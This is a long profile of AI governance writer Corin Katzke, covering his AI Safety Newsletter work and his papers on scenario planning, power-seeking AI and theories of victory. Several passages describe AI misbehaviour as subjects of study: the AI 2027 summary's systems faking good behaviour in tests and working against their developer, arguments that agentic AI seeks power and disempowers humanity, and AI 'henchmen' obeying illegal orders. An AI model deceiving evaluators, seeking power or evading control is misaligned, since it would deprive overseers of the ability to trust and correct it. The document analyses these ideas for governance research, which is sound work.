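# Corin Katzke: career, the AI Safety Newsletter and his writing on AI governance

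## Who Corin Katzke is and where he has worked

Corin Katzke is an American writer and researcher on AI governance, the laws, institutions, treaties and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. From 2023 into 2025 he co-wrote the AI Safety Newsletter (AISN), which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes for readers without a technical background. In 2024 he also published strategy papers with Convergence Analysis, a small research organisation. He has since gone to Harvard Law School.

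His best-known work, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), argues that a country racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) would endanger the security it was racing to protect. The paper defines ASI as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. This argument is the main reason to read him. The newsletter is the larger body of work, but he shared its bylines, so it is hard to tell which parts are his.

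Few people have written about Katzke himself, and the fullest account of his career is a four-sentence profile from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation where he was a fellow in the summer of 2026. The profile, *Corin Katzke*, describes him as a Summer Research Fellow in US law and policy and a "rising 2L" at Harvard Law School, meaning a student between the first and second years of a three-year degree. It says he has a B.A. in philosophy from Yale and worked at CAIS before law school. It does not mention Convergence Analysis, which published most of his signed research. It also gives no dates for Yale, so it is unknown whether he had already graduated when he began writing for CAIS.

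### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. It says its purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. It does technical research, advises on policy and engages the public, including through the AI Safety Newsletter.

The most extreme of those large-scale risks is existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. In his writing, Katzke treats the possibility as serious enough to plan for, and in *The Manhattan Trap* he and Futerman decline to say how likely humans would be to lose control of an ASI.

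Katzke joined the EA Forum in March 2023. The forum is the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where much writing on AI risk first circulates. His profile there lists newsletter issues that he signed with CAIS, Hendrycks and other contributors, the earliest of which is number 24, from October 2023.

His job at CAIS is less clear. CAIS credits him as a writer of the newsletter, though people commonly describe him as its editor. *AI Safety Newsletter #51* (15 April 2025) introduces him as "also an author of this newsletter". Reletter's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a commercial directory page, lists him among the authors as an "AI governance researcher", but a directory is weak evidence for a job title.

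The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does use the title of editor. Its undated advertisement, *Newsletter Editor*, offers $80,000 to $110,000 a year for someone to choose the stories, subject to the executive director's approval, and to draft, edit and publish a weekly issue. The job could be full-time or part-time, in San Francisco or remote. Katzke may have done some or all of that work, but nothing connects him to the job, and CAIS itself calls him an "author".

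It is also unclear whether Katzke was on the CAIS staff for the whole period. LawAI's statement that he "worked at" CAIS suggests a job of some kind. But in 2025 he and Futerman condensed their paper for a general audience in AI Frontiers, a publication for expert commentary that CAIS launched in April of that year. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) ends with a note calling them "guest contributors", which would be an odd description of a CAIS employee. The label may mean only that neither man was on the magazine's staff, since AI Frontiers had its own staff writers and the label also had to cover Futerman, who was at the University of Oxford.

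### Convergence Analysis

Katzke's other affiliation was with Convergence Analysis, a much smaller and more inward-looking organisation. It began as a research collaboration on existential risk strategy, which David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain ran from 2017 to 2021. In March 2024, *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) introduced it as a nonprofit think tank with three programmes. One studied possible AI futures, another examined specific policy proposals such as a registry of AI chips, and the third produced books and podcasts for the public.

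Katzke did much of his work in Convergence's programme on AI futures, which it later called AI Clarity. The programme used scenario planning: when nobody can forecast reliably, researchers describe several plausible futures and look for strategies that work across them. When Kristoffersson and Cheng announced the programme, the only finished article they could cite was Katzke's. Published in February 2024 as part of a Convergence Analysis series, it argued that AI governance lacked the strategic clarity to choose between its options.

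In a later post in the series, Convergence Analysis described the central goal of this part of AI governance as "existential security", a condition in which existential risk from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. That is a narrower aim than most people who work on AI policy would give. AI governance also includes regulating discrimination in hiring software and deciding copyright claims. Katzke's research belongs to the part of the field that works backwards from the worst outcomes.

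Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports a budget of $950,000 for the year, most of it for salaries, and 20 articles by a nine-person team. The money came from individual philanthropists and from funders concerned with existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In March 2025, the organisation had enough money to last until June.

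Katzke was plainly part of this group, but it is hard to establish on what terms. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the AI Clarity team referred to his scenario-planning paper as "our previous post". *The Manhattan Trap*, dated December 2024, lists Convergence Analysis as his affiliation and gives a Convergence email address for correspondence. The impact review, however, lists his papers without naming him. The organisation's headcounts do little to clarify his terms. Kristoffersson and Cheng wrote of a team of ten in March 2024, while the review gives a figure of eight for the start of the year.

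### Two lines of work at once

Corin Katzke's work for the AI Safety Newsletter overlapped with his work for the think tank Convergence. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the EA Forum, has a page titled *Corin Katzke* that lists posts under his name from October 2023 to July 2024. Between 10 February and 9 July 2024, the posts alternate between the two kinds of work, with five Convergence pieces and seven newsletter issues. A 40-minute essay on whether AI systems will come to seek power went up on 8 April, four days before a newsletter issue. His paper on long-term strategy went up on 21 June, three days after another issue.

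Katzke's roles at Convergence and CAIS overlapped into 2025. *The Manhattan Trap* gave his affiliation as Convergence in December 2024, and four months later CAIS still described him as an author of its newsletter. One or both roles may have been part-time or freelance, but neither organisation has said whether they were.

Katzke was summarising each fortnight's news for the public while also writing long papers on what governments should do about it. These roles overlapped in April 2025, when issue 51 of the newsletter recommended the AI Frontiers article he had co-written and disclosed the connection in the same sentence.

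### Law school and LawAI

Katzke probably entered Harvard Law School in autumn 2025, judging by his LawAI profile. The profile is undated, but stored copies come from 2026, and a student about to begin the second year in summer 2026 would normally have started the previous autumn. That date also fits with his presence on the newsletter in spring 2025. If he has kept to the usual timetable, he is now in his second year.

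After his first year, Katzke spent the summer as a fellow in the US track at LawAI, which works on the legal side of questions he had already been writing about. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes it as an independent think tank that researches and advises on the legal challenges AI poses. It has teams for US law and policy, EU law and what it calls legal frontiers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its core staff grew from 20 to 28 in a year. LawAI's advertisement for the *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* describes a ten-week, full-time post for graduate law students, professionals and academics, with a stipend of $1,500 to $2,400 a week.

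Before he arrived, according to Convergence, LawAI researchers had used *Soft Nationalization*, its August 2024 study of how the US government might take partial control of AI companies, and Convergence had given a presentation on the subject at Harvard.

The fellowship is the most recent thing on record about him. He no longer seems to write for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), as his name is not on any issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* from June to November 2026. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks are named on every issue from that period, and Alice Blair on two.

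### His legal interests and law-following AI

LawAI lists his research interests as national security law, democratic resilience and law-following AI. The first two continue his earlier work fairly directly. National security law governs what a state may do in the name of defence, including military action, intelligence gathering and secrecy, and Katzke had already written at length about superintelligence as a security problem. Democratic resilience is an elected government's ability to survive attempts to subvert it. Before he went to law school, he and Futerman had raised the legal question of how courts could enforce their rulings against an agency that controlled an ASI, in their AI Frontiers article.

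Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at LawAI, and three co-authors developed the more recent idea of law-following AI in *Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws* (2025), and LawAI held a workshop on it the same year. Katzke knew O'Keefe's work by then, since *The Manhattan Trap* cites an earlier O'Keefe essay on how the United States and its allies could lead in AI. Katzke does not appear to have published anything on law-following AI, so the reasoning below is that of O'Keefe and his co-authors, and it is unknown how much of it Katzke accepts.

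The proposal concerns AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. Such an agent can also commit fraud, break into a network or run an unlawful surveillance programme. Developers generally want an agent to be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but O'Keefe and his co-authors want it to refuse an illegal order, whoever gives it.

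Much of the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law rests on what limits illegal orders today. A president or chief executive who wants something unlawful done usually needs other people to do it, and some of them will refuse, stall or tell a reporter, partly from conscience and partly because they could go to prison. A perfectly obedient AI agent would have neither reason to resist, and a leader with enough such agents would no longer need the reluctant humans. O'Keefe and his co-authors call these systems "AI henchmen". They therefore think the requirement matters most in high-stakes settings, with government as the leading example, and they want agents in those settings to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws that includes the core of constitutional and criminal law.

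O'Keefe and his co-authors also think it has become feasible to make AI agents obey the law. Earlier scholars who wanted computers to do this imagined translating statutes into code rule by rule, which works badly for a word like "reasonable". Current language models can read a statute and reason about how it applies. The legal change would be larger than the technical one, because the law would have to place duties directly on AI agents, not just on people and companies as it does now. They compare this to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

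Some lawyers doubt that AI agents call for much new law. Roden (2026), in *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?*, reports a Harvard Law School lecturer's view that the law on dogs already provides a framework. Under traditional common law, someone who keeps a wolf is liable for any harm it does, however careful they were, while the owner of a Pomeranian is liable mainly if they had reason to know it bites. The animal itself has no duties. On that model, a court would ask what kind of bot caused the harm and who kept it, and the prospect of paying damages would make keepers careful. The model seems to suit a shopping agent that empties the wrong bank account, but it fits less well where the keeper is a government official with legal immunity, or where the harm is a seizure of power that leaves no court able to award damages.

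A more serious objection is that an agent which obeys the law is only as good as the law and whoever decides what the law is. A government bent on entrenching itself can amend statutes, appoint compliant judges or have its own lawyers certify that a doubtful order is legal. Human officials sometimes refuse lawful orders that they find monstrous, but a strictly law-following agent would carry them out. Proponents can answer that having to change the law first would slow a would-be autocrat and make secrecy harder, and that an agent bound by the constitution as well as by statute would still refuse the crudest moves. That answer depends on whether the agent, when the law is contested, defers to the executive's reading, waits for a court or relies on its own judgement. If it relies on its own judgement, the people who trained it have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

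## What the AI Safety Newsletter is and what he contributed

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started the AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) in spring 2023. A typical issue has two or three stories of several paragraphs each, followed by a list of short news items with links. Many paragraphs open with a bold sentence that gives the main point. Some issues have only one main story, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. CAIS emails each issue to subscribers, posts copies on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and publishes a narrated version, which usually ran about ten minutes in 2025.

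The 19 issues that Katzke signed in 2025 came out about 15 days apart on average, with gaps of one to four weeks, although on LessWrong the Center for AI Safety describes the newsletter as weekly.

The front page of the AI Safety Newsletter lists "over 23,000 subscribers", without a date. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, saved a copy of one issue's page in March 2026, and that copy lists over 44,000. The lower count is probably older. Neither figure measures how many people open the emails, and there has been little public discussion of the newsletter. On the EA Forum, where readers vote posts up or down, issue 5 reached 60 points, but issues 29 and 30 got 5 and 7.

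### His byline record

Katzke's name first appears on issues 15 and 16 of the newsletter, from summer 2023, a few months before the earliest issue on his EA Forum profile. LessWrong's list of his posts up to February 2025 includes 23 distinct issues: 15, 16, 24, 26, 27, 29, 30 and 32 to 47.

CAIS's own credits match that list wherever the two can be compared, except on issue 45. The Center for AI Safety credits him on the same issues in its EA Forum collection, which includes most of the first 33. In its podcast feed, it signed issue 45, a review of CAIS's year, alone. The feed also has 17 issues from after February 2025 under the names of Katzke and Dan Hendrycks, the last dated 16 October 2025. That brings his total to 39 issues, or 40 with issue 45. From issue 32, in March 2024, until he left, he signed every issue except possibly issue 45.

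| Issues with Katzke's name | Period | Known co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 24, 26, 27, 29, 30, 32, 33 | July 2023 to April 2024 | Aidan O'Gara and Hendrycks on all; Allison Huang on 26 and 27; Alexa Pan on 33 |
| 36 | May 2024 | Julius Simonelli, Hendrycks |
| 41 to 44 | September to November 2024 | Hendrycks on all; Simonelli, Pan and Andrew Zeng on some |
| 46 to 63, and a second issue also numbered 63 | January to October 2025 | Hendrycks |

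His share of the work seems to have grown. O'Gara was listed before him on every issue they shared from issue 24 to issue 33. By the end of May Katzke was listed first, and from January 2025 his only named co-author was the organisation's director. Katzke wrote most of the 2025 issues himself if CAIS already had one person draft each issue, as its advertisement for an editor describes. This is an inference from the order of names and a job description.

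### Issue 34 and the promises to the UK

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, from spring 2024, led with a story about the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Citing the news site Politico, the writers reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test its models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

The writers presented the companies' side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company only has to follow American rules, and other sources worried about leaked trade secrets and slower releases. The writers concluded that AI companies "should not be trusted to follow through on safety commitments" that conflict with their business interests, and that governments should make such commitments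 legally binding.

That conclusion depended on what the companies had promised. The first version of the story, which survives on LessWrong as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #34*, stated flatly that leading labs had committed in November 2023 to share their models with the institute before release. A reader commented on the EA Forum copy that they had seen no good source for this and suspected that Politico had garbled it.

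O'Gara replied that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. A government press release had described the plan similarly, but nobody had published the text of an agreement. O'Gara thought the companies had probably made some verbal promise and then violated its spirit, but he accepted that they had not broken "specific concrete commitments released in writing". A commenter then suggested that the agreement might have covered only a session on safety testing at the UK's AI summit. O'Gara agreed that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had not violated it.

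He then rewrote the opening paragraph to attribute the promise to Sunak's announcement and to say that Politico's reporting "suggests", rather than "shows", that the commitments fell through. But he didn't change the headline, "AI Labs Fail to Uphold Safety Commitments", or the conclusion about trust, although the evidence for both was now weaker. The LessWrong copy kept the old opening. Three companies did release models without giving the institute early access, which is a reason to doubt that companies will volunteer for testing but much weaker evidence that they break their word.

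In the rest of the issue, the writers praised a proposal from four senators to license the training of very large AI models, and they ended a story on military AI with open questions. The story covers reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to pick targets in Gaza, along with the Israeli military's denial. In its introduction, the writers also claim, loosely, that the United States had massively increased military AI spending in that year's budget, but the figure they cite, a 1,500% rise, is for the *potential* value of defence contracts between August 2022 and August 2023.

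### Issue 36 and the case for binding law

On 30 May 2024, Katzke, Simonelli and Hendrycks returned to the subject in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*. Sixteen technology companies had just agreed at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and possibly halt development if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic calls such a plan a responsible scaling policy.

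The writers accepted that these policies help as one layer of defence, but objected that nobody can enforce them, so a company can drop one "without serious repercussions" once it conflicts with profit. They cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, who had argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot govern themselves. They proposed that regulation start with legal duties on chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers. Because AI developers need large numbers of scarce chips, these duties would let a government see who is building what. The writers also advised their own movement to stop devoting most of its political energy to winning more voluntary promises.

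This is closer to an editorial than a news report, and the best reply to it is a reader's comment underneath. The reader agreed that binding law would be stronger but disputed that companies can break promises with little consequence. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established procedures, and in many industries voluntary rules were the first step towards legal ones. The reader also worried that companies would have little reason to make promises if campaigners dismissed each one as soon as they had won it.

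The reader's point about law has held up well. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, now law, which requires developers to publish the kind of safety plan that some companies had already adopted voluntarily. But the act is also what the writers were asking for. The two sides differ mainly over whether campaigning for voluntary promises speeds up such laws or diverts effort from them, and a single law is not enough evidence to settle that.

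In a small lapse, Issue 36 also links to a new report from Convergence Analysis without mentioning that the issue's first-named author was publishing research with Convergence at the time.

### Issue 51, AI Frontiers and AI 2027

Katzke and Hendrycks handled a similar conflict of interest more carefully in issue 51, in April 2025. The first story openly advertised AI Frontiers, CAIS's new magazine, with a sentence and a quotation for each of six articles. The first article listed was by Katzke and Futerman, and a note in parentheses disclosed Katzke's connection to the newsletter.

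The second story summarised *AI 2027*, a scenario from a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own research, first building an AI that outperforms every human programmer and then one that outperforms every human AI researcher. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of the second system at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company then discovers that the system is working against it. In one ending the company carries on and humans lose control, and in the other it slows down to build something safer.

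Katzke and Hendrycks covered the causes of the danger as well as the plot. AI systems learn to fake good behaviour in tests, leaders are unwilling to pause because they fear falling behind China, and a handful of people make the decisions in secret. The summary takes about five minutes in the narrated version, and a newcomer could follow it. But it has almost no criticism. Katzke and Hendrycks did not question the dates, and the only disagreement they spelled out was that "deterrence could play a larger role in an ASI race".

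### What a shared byline can show

The view of deterrence in that remark was certainly Hendrycks's. The month before, he had published a national security strategy centred on deterrence, written with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and the newsletter had summarised it. The remark can't be taken as Katzke's own opinion, because he may have shared the view or may have been stating the position of the organisation whose newsletter it was.

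Throughout the newsletter, "we" means CAIS. Katzke's byline is evidence that he worked on an issue, but it doesn't show which sentences he wrote or whether he agreed with every judgement. In the dispute over issue 34, O'Gara wrote the only correction whose author is known. A clear exception to the collective voice is a short "note from Corin" in the issue of 24 September 2025, where Katzke wrote in the first person that he was leaving to start law school and planned to keep writing about AI in a personal newsletter called *Conditionals*. His signed research is much better evidence of his opinions on policy than the newsletter is.

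### The newsletter as a source of news

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calls itself a "research and advocacy organization" in its advertisement for an editor. It therefore reports on a field in which it also publishes research and campaigns for laws, and this affects which stories its newsletter covers. Six of the eight issues from January to April 2025 gave a main story to something CAIS or its director had produced or run, including a benchmark, a policy paper and a competition. An outside editor would probably have run fewer of these stories.

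The political conflicts of interest matter more. Issue 34 described a California bill as a promising way to make safety commitments binding. The description matches SB 1047, which the affiliated CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored. Issue 34 does not mention the connection, though CAIS disclosed it that October when it reported the governor's veto. The problem continued after Katzke left. The lead story on 24 November 2026 covered accusations of recklessness against Anthropic, and CAIS had organised the statement behind them.

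Still, the newsletter does some things general news outlets rarely do. It covered SB 1047 from the debate through the veto to the weaker bill California's legislature passed a year later, and it explained each step for readers unfamiliar with legislation. Its links let readers check most claims against the original sources, and critics can object on the forum copies, which is how the error in issue 34 came to light. CAIS is also fairly open about what it wants. The newsletter is a good guide to what happened in AI policy and where to read more, but readers should check the linked source before trusting a headline about whether a company has broken a promise or how important a CAIS paper is.

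### Who took over

CAIS began looking for Katzke's replacement before his last issue, telling readers in September 2025 that it wanted a new writer. It repeated the notice in that issue and advertised for a newsletter editor the same autumn. Alice Blair and Hendrycks signed the next issue, on 29 October. Nick Stockton signed the three after that, the last on 2 February 2026, when CAIS was again asking for an editor.

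By June, Laura Hiscott had taken over the job. Hiscott (2026) wrote issue 74, on the Pope's encyclical and on using the threat of AI betrayal to deter reckless use, and the Center for AI Safety has listed her first on every issue since, up to number 86 on 24 November. The titles in the Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026) cover a wider range of topics than Katzke's did in 2025, including AI wellbeing, automated warfare and the US midterm elections. The schedule has also become more regular, with an issue every second Tuesday since late July.

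## His research on planning for uncertain AI futures

Most of the research published under Katzke's name is about how to choose a strategy when nobody knows how AI will develop. He wrote two papers alone in early 2024, one on scenario planning and one on whether AI systems will seek power. He wrote the rest with others. Apart from his work with Futerman, he is first author on only one of the main joint papers, which he wrote with his Convergence colleague Justin Bullock about what lasting success would look like.

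### Scenario planning

Katzke opened *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from February 2024, by arguing that nobody can forecast AI well enough to base a strategy on it. AI researchers disagree widely, and in a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, their answers also changed with the wording of the question. Specialist forecasters only narrowly beat chance, by one analysis, in a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. No base rate exists for the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

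He also cited a tournament in which experts and proven forecasters debated existential risks for months and still disagreed about AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers may have picked the wrong experts. A reader quoted a participant who had noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning.

Katzke wanted to supplement forecasting with scenario planning, which tests a strategy against several plausible futures. Planners build these futures by choosing "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which strategies can work. Common ones are timelines (how long until transformative AI arrives), how fast progress is after that, and how hard the systems are to control. Each scenario combines one value for every parameter. Katzke's example combines three timelines with three levels of technical difficulty to produce nine scenarios.

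Parameters need to be studied together because they interact. For example, most people would prefer to have 20 years rather than five to prepare for human-level AI, and would prefer that it be easy to control. But if it is easy to control, the five-year future might be better because the benefits would come sooner.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible scenarios, and Katzke thought a person could reason through four to six parameters at most. He described a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 parameters with a total of 47 possible values, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Kilian's team surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the answers to four representative futures. Katzke objected that futures based on expert forecasts are only as reliable as the forecasts.

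A reader objected that experts might give very different dates for human-level AI and still agree on what an early date would lead to, in which case the four futures could be sounder than the forecasts behind them. Katzke accepted the principle but doubted that experts agree on enough. Fourteen variables make 91 pairs (14 × 13 / 2), each with a relationship to agree on. Because wording affects experts' answers, a survey might also miss agreement that exists. He allowed that conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") might suffer less from this problem, and he wanted data on it. The figure of 91 probably overstates the difficulty, because many of the pairs would hardly matter to any given strategy, though it also leaves out interactions among three or more variables.

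Katzke acknowledged that scenario planning still requires forecasting. Most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, so someone has to judge which futures are more likely. Scenario planning lets forecasters concentrate on the questions that would change a decision.

In May 2024, Bullock, Katzke and colleagues turned the approach into a research agenda, *AI Clarity*. They identified futures in which transformative AI arrives within a decade as among the most dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later consulted Convergence's scenario programme informally while writing its own scenarios.

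Convergence Analysis' *Thousands of malicious actors on the future of AI misuse*, posted on 1 April 2024, is an April Fools' joke about the kind of survey Katzke had just criticised. It presents a fictional survey of 2,779 malicious actors about their plans, so its numbers are not research data.

In the scenario paper, Katzke wrote that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was designed with only two dangers in mind, deliberate misuse and AI systems that act and copy themselves autonomously. A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic replied, in a personal capacity, that the company was also thinking about accidents and competitive pressures. Katzke answered that he had meant only what the policy explicitly listed. In a December 2023 comment, he had defended a charitable reading of the phrase "responsible scaling", five months before he co-signed the newsletter issue that called voluntary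 commitments insufficient. The two positions are compatible, since a company can make a commitment sincerely even if a law is still needed to back it up.

### Whether advanced AI will seek power

In April 2024 Katzke took up a single strategic parameter, agency, in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*. He worked from an argument that Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had set out in six premises:

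1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive enough to use anyway.
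4. Some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Katzke reduced this to two claims, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic systems will seek power. To do so, he assumed a system that outperforms humans at every important task, and so would understand power and succeed if it tried to gain it. He admitted that this was "not an innocuous assumption". It leaves out anything people might do to resist, which many sceptics would raise first.

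He took his account of agency from the philosophy of action. On this account, an agent has something like beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it should be, and intentions, which are commitments to a plan that it keeps until it has a reason to reconsider. A chess program is a minimal agent by this standard. The important questions are how complex an agent's picture of the world is and how rational the agent is. An agent is more rational the better its beliefs fit the facts and each other, and the better its actions serve its goals.

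The usual link between agency and power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. In Katzke's account of the reasoning, a superintelligent agent's goal might as well be a random pick from all possible goals, and power helps with most of them. Because the agent does whatever helps it reach its goal, it will seek power.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had argued against the claim that power helps with most possible goals. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources. Gallow found that an agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open later. But this tendency might be much too slight to predict that the agent would seek power.

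Katzke largely accepted this but thought random goals were the wrong test, because people will try to give AI systems the kinds of goals people have and will train them on human data. Money, status and influence help with most things humans want, whereas Gallow's counterexamples look nothing like ordinary human goals. This argument is the strongest part of the paper, and it restores much of the worry that Gallow had removed.

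The best objection is that a system that picked up human goals might also pick up human restraint. Katzke remarks elsewhere in the paper that most humans presumably don't intend to take over the world, although nearly all of them would find more power useful. He could answer that people hold back partly because they would fail or be punished, and that a system able to outdo everyone would have less to fear. Philosophy can't settle which effect would be stronger, and Katzke said that the question needed empirical work.

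He was more doubtful that a superintelligent agent would do whatever served its goals. Carlsmith had distinguished "clean" agents, which have a distinct goal and reason towards it, from "messy" ones, which act on a mix of habits and competing impulses. A messy system could be superhuman at its usual work and never try to seize power, because none of its habits lead it to do so.

It might not stay messy, though. Katzke suggested that being more rational helps with nearly any goal, so an agent rational enough to notice this, and able to modify itself, would keep making itself more rational. He called the threshold the "point of critical rationality". If this threshold exists, the time to worry may come before any system seeks power. This is his most original idea in the paper and the most speculative. He had no evidence for such a threshold, and a system with competing impulses would first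 have to settle which of them its improvements should serve.

Another objection to the argument is that advanced AI won't be a single agent. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler pictured it as a collection of services, each with a limited task such as translation. Katzke replied that Drexler had shown only that AI *could* develop this way. A single agent might be easier to build, and the first company to build one might gain a great deal. A collection of services can also behave as one agent, much as a state does despite its rival parties. AI companies have since built general-purpose agents, so Katzke's caution about Drexler's view looks right, at least as a prediction of what they would choose to build.

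The argument assumes that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Katzke wrote that this entails denying that reason can discover truths about what one ought to do, which is too strong. That follows only if knowing such a truth is enough to make an agent act on it, and philosophers who believe in moral truths disagree about whether it is.

He ended with four scenarios and a rough strategy for each, which he labelled speculative.

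| | Power-seeking by default | No power-seeking by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents by default** | Avoid building transformative AI | Treat AI systems as collaborators, perhaps as peers, and turn to other risks |
| **No agents by default** | Avoid building agents, and use AI services to develop defences against them | Treat AI systems as tools and concentrate on risks such as misuse |

### What would count as success

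In their June 2024 paper, *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Katzke and Bullock turned from what could go wrong to what success would require. A theory of victory combines an "endgame", a lasting state of existential security, with a strategy for reaching it. They thought it easier to work towards one outcome than to avoid many, just as a new chess player may do better to learn one reliable opening than to memorise every trap. The paper is now optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, part of an online course.

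They require the theory's endgame to keep existential risk from AI negligible for a very long time and to leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily at once. It must also specify what people should do, which rules out hoping for an unexpected technical barrier. The theory should hold up across the plausible scenarios, and may need a different plan for each. They think nuclear deterrence fails because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

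The first test depends on how low a risk counts as negligible. In his February paper, Katzke had argued that a low, steady risk isn't good enough, because a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. He wanted the risk to keep falling. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 2%. A commenter pointed out that a steady risk would also be sustainable if it were so low that failure took many millions of years on average. Katzke agreed that an average of "millions of years" would be enough.

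Four months later he and Bullock set a far lower standard, an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". At a constant rate of failure, an average of 1,000 years means roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe each century, which is hard to call negligible, compared with 0.01% for an average of a million years. The lower standard makes sense only for a temporary period in which humanity works out something safer.

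Katzke and Bullock weighed three candidates. The first was a moratorium, in which states would agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. It would be secure while it lasted, and humanity could lift it later. Their main worry was that states and companies have strong reasons to cheat, so enforcement would need powerful international institutions with control over computing power.

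One commenter argued that as algorithms improve, a dangerous system will need less and less hardware, until it might run on a laptop. A permanent moratorium would then have to cover personal computers and phones as well as data centres. Another reader replied that algorithms can't improve for ever. However, they only have to improve enough for a dangerous system to run on a laptop. The first commenter's objection is the strongest in the comments, and it counts against a permanent ban much more than a temporary one. The same commenter guessed that controlling data centres alone might work for 10 or 20 years. Katzke had suggested in February that a more achievable plan could buy time for a lasting one.

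The second candidate is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone from building a rival. Katzke and Bullock compared it to Bertrand Russell's suggestion after Hiroshima that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but only if its builders could control it, and a mistake in its design might be permanent. If humans kept the power to overrule it, the wrong people might gain that power.

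A reader on the EA Forum objected that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly to Soviet spies and would lose an AI monopoly the same way. One of the authors answered that the leading country could use its AI to defend its own networks, but added that this was not an endorsement. This defense would be available only once the system was running, so spies could still steal the work during development.

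The last candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments would speed up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity, and hold back those that mainly help attackers. Companies have little reason to do this on their own, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. The commenter who worried about laptops thought attackers have the advantage with known technology, since many friendly AI systems might not stop one hostile one. Katzke and Bullock suspected that defensive acceleration would work better alongside something like a moratorium than alone.

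None of the three clearly passes every test, and Katzke and Bullock declined to choose one, but they urged others in AI governance to state their preferred theories. They also asked for someone to map the theories that different groups hold. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, has since provided such a map, though there is no sign that Katzke and Bullock prompted it.

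### What governments might do

Katzke also co-wrote three papers about governments, all of which list other authors ahead of him. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, 2024) looks for gaps in the US government's ability to detect AI emergencies in time and respond to them. It uses three scenarios: a company loses control of an AI that is speeding up its own research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. The scenarios are meant to be plausible, not necessarily likely.

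Their most useful finding was a gap in detection. An executive order by President Biden required developers to report the results of safety tests, but if researchers noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test, nobody had to tell the government. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with company staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the federal rules they wanted to strengthen no longer exist.

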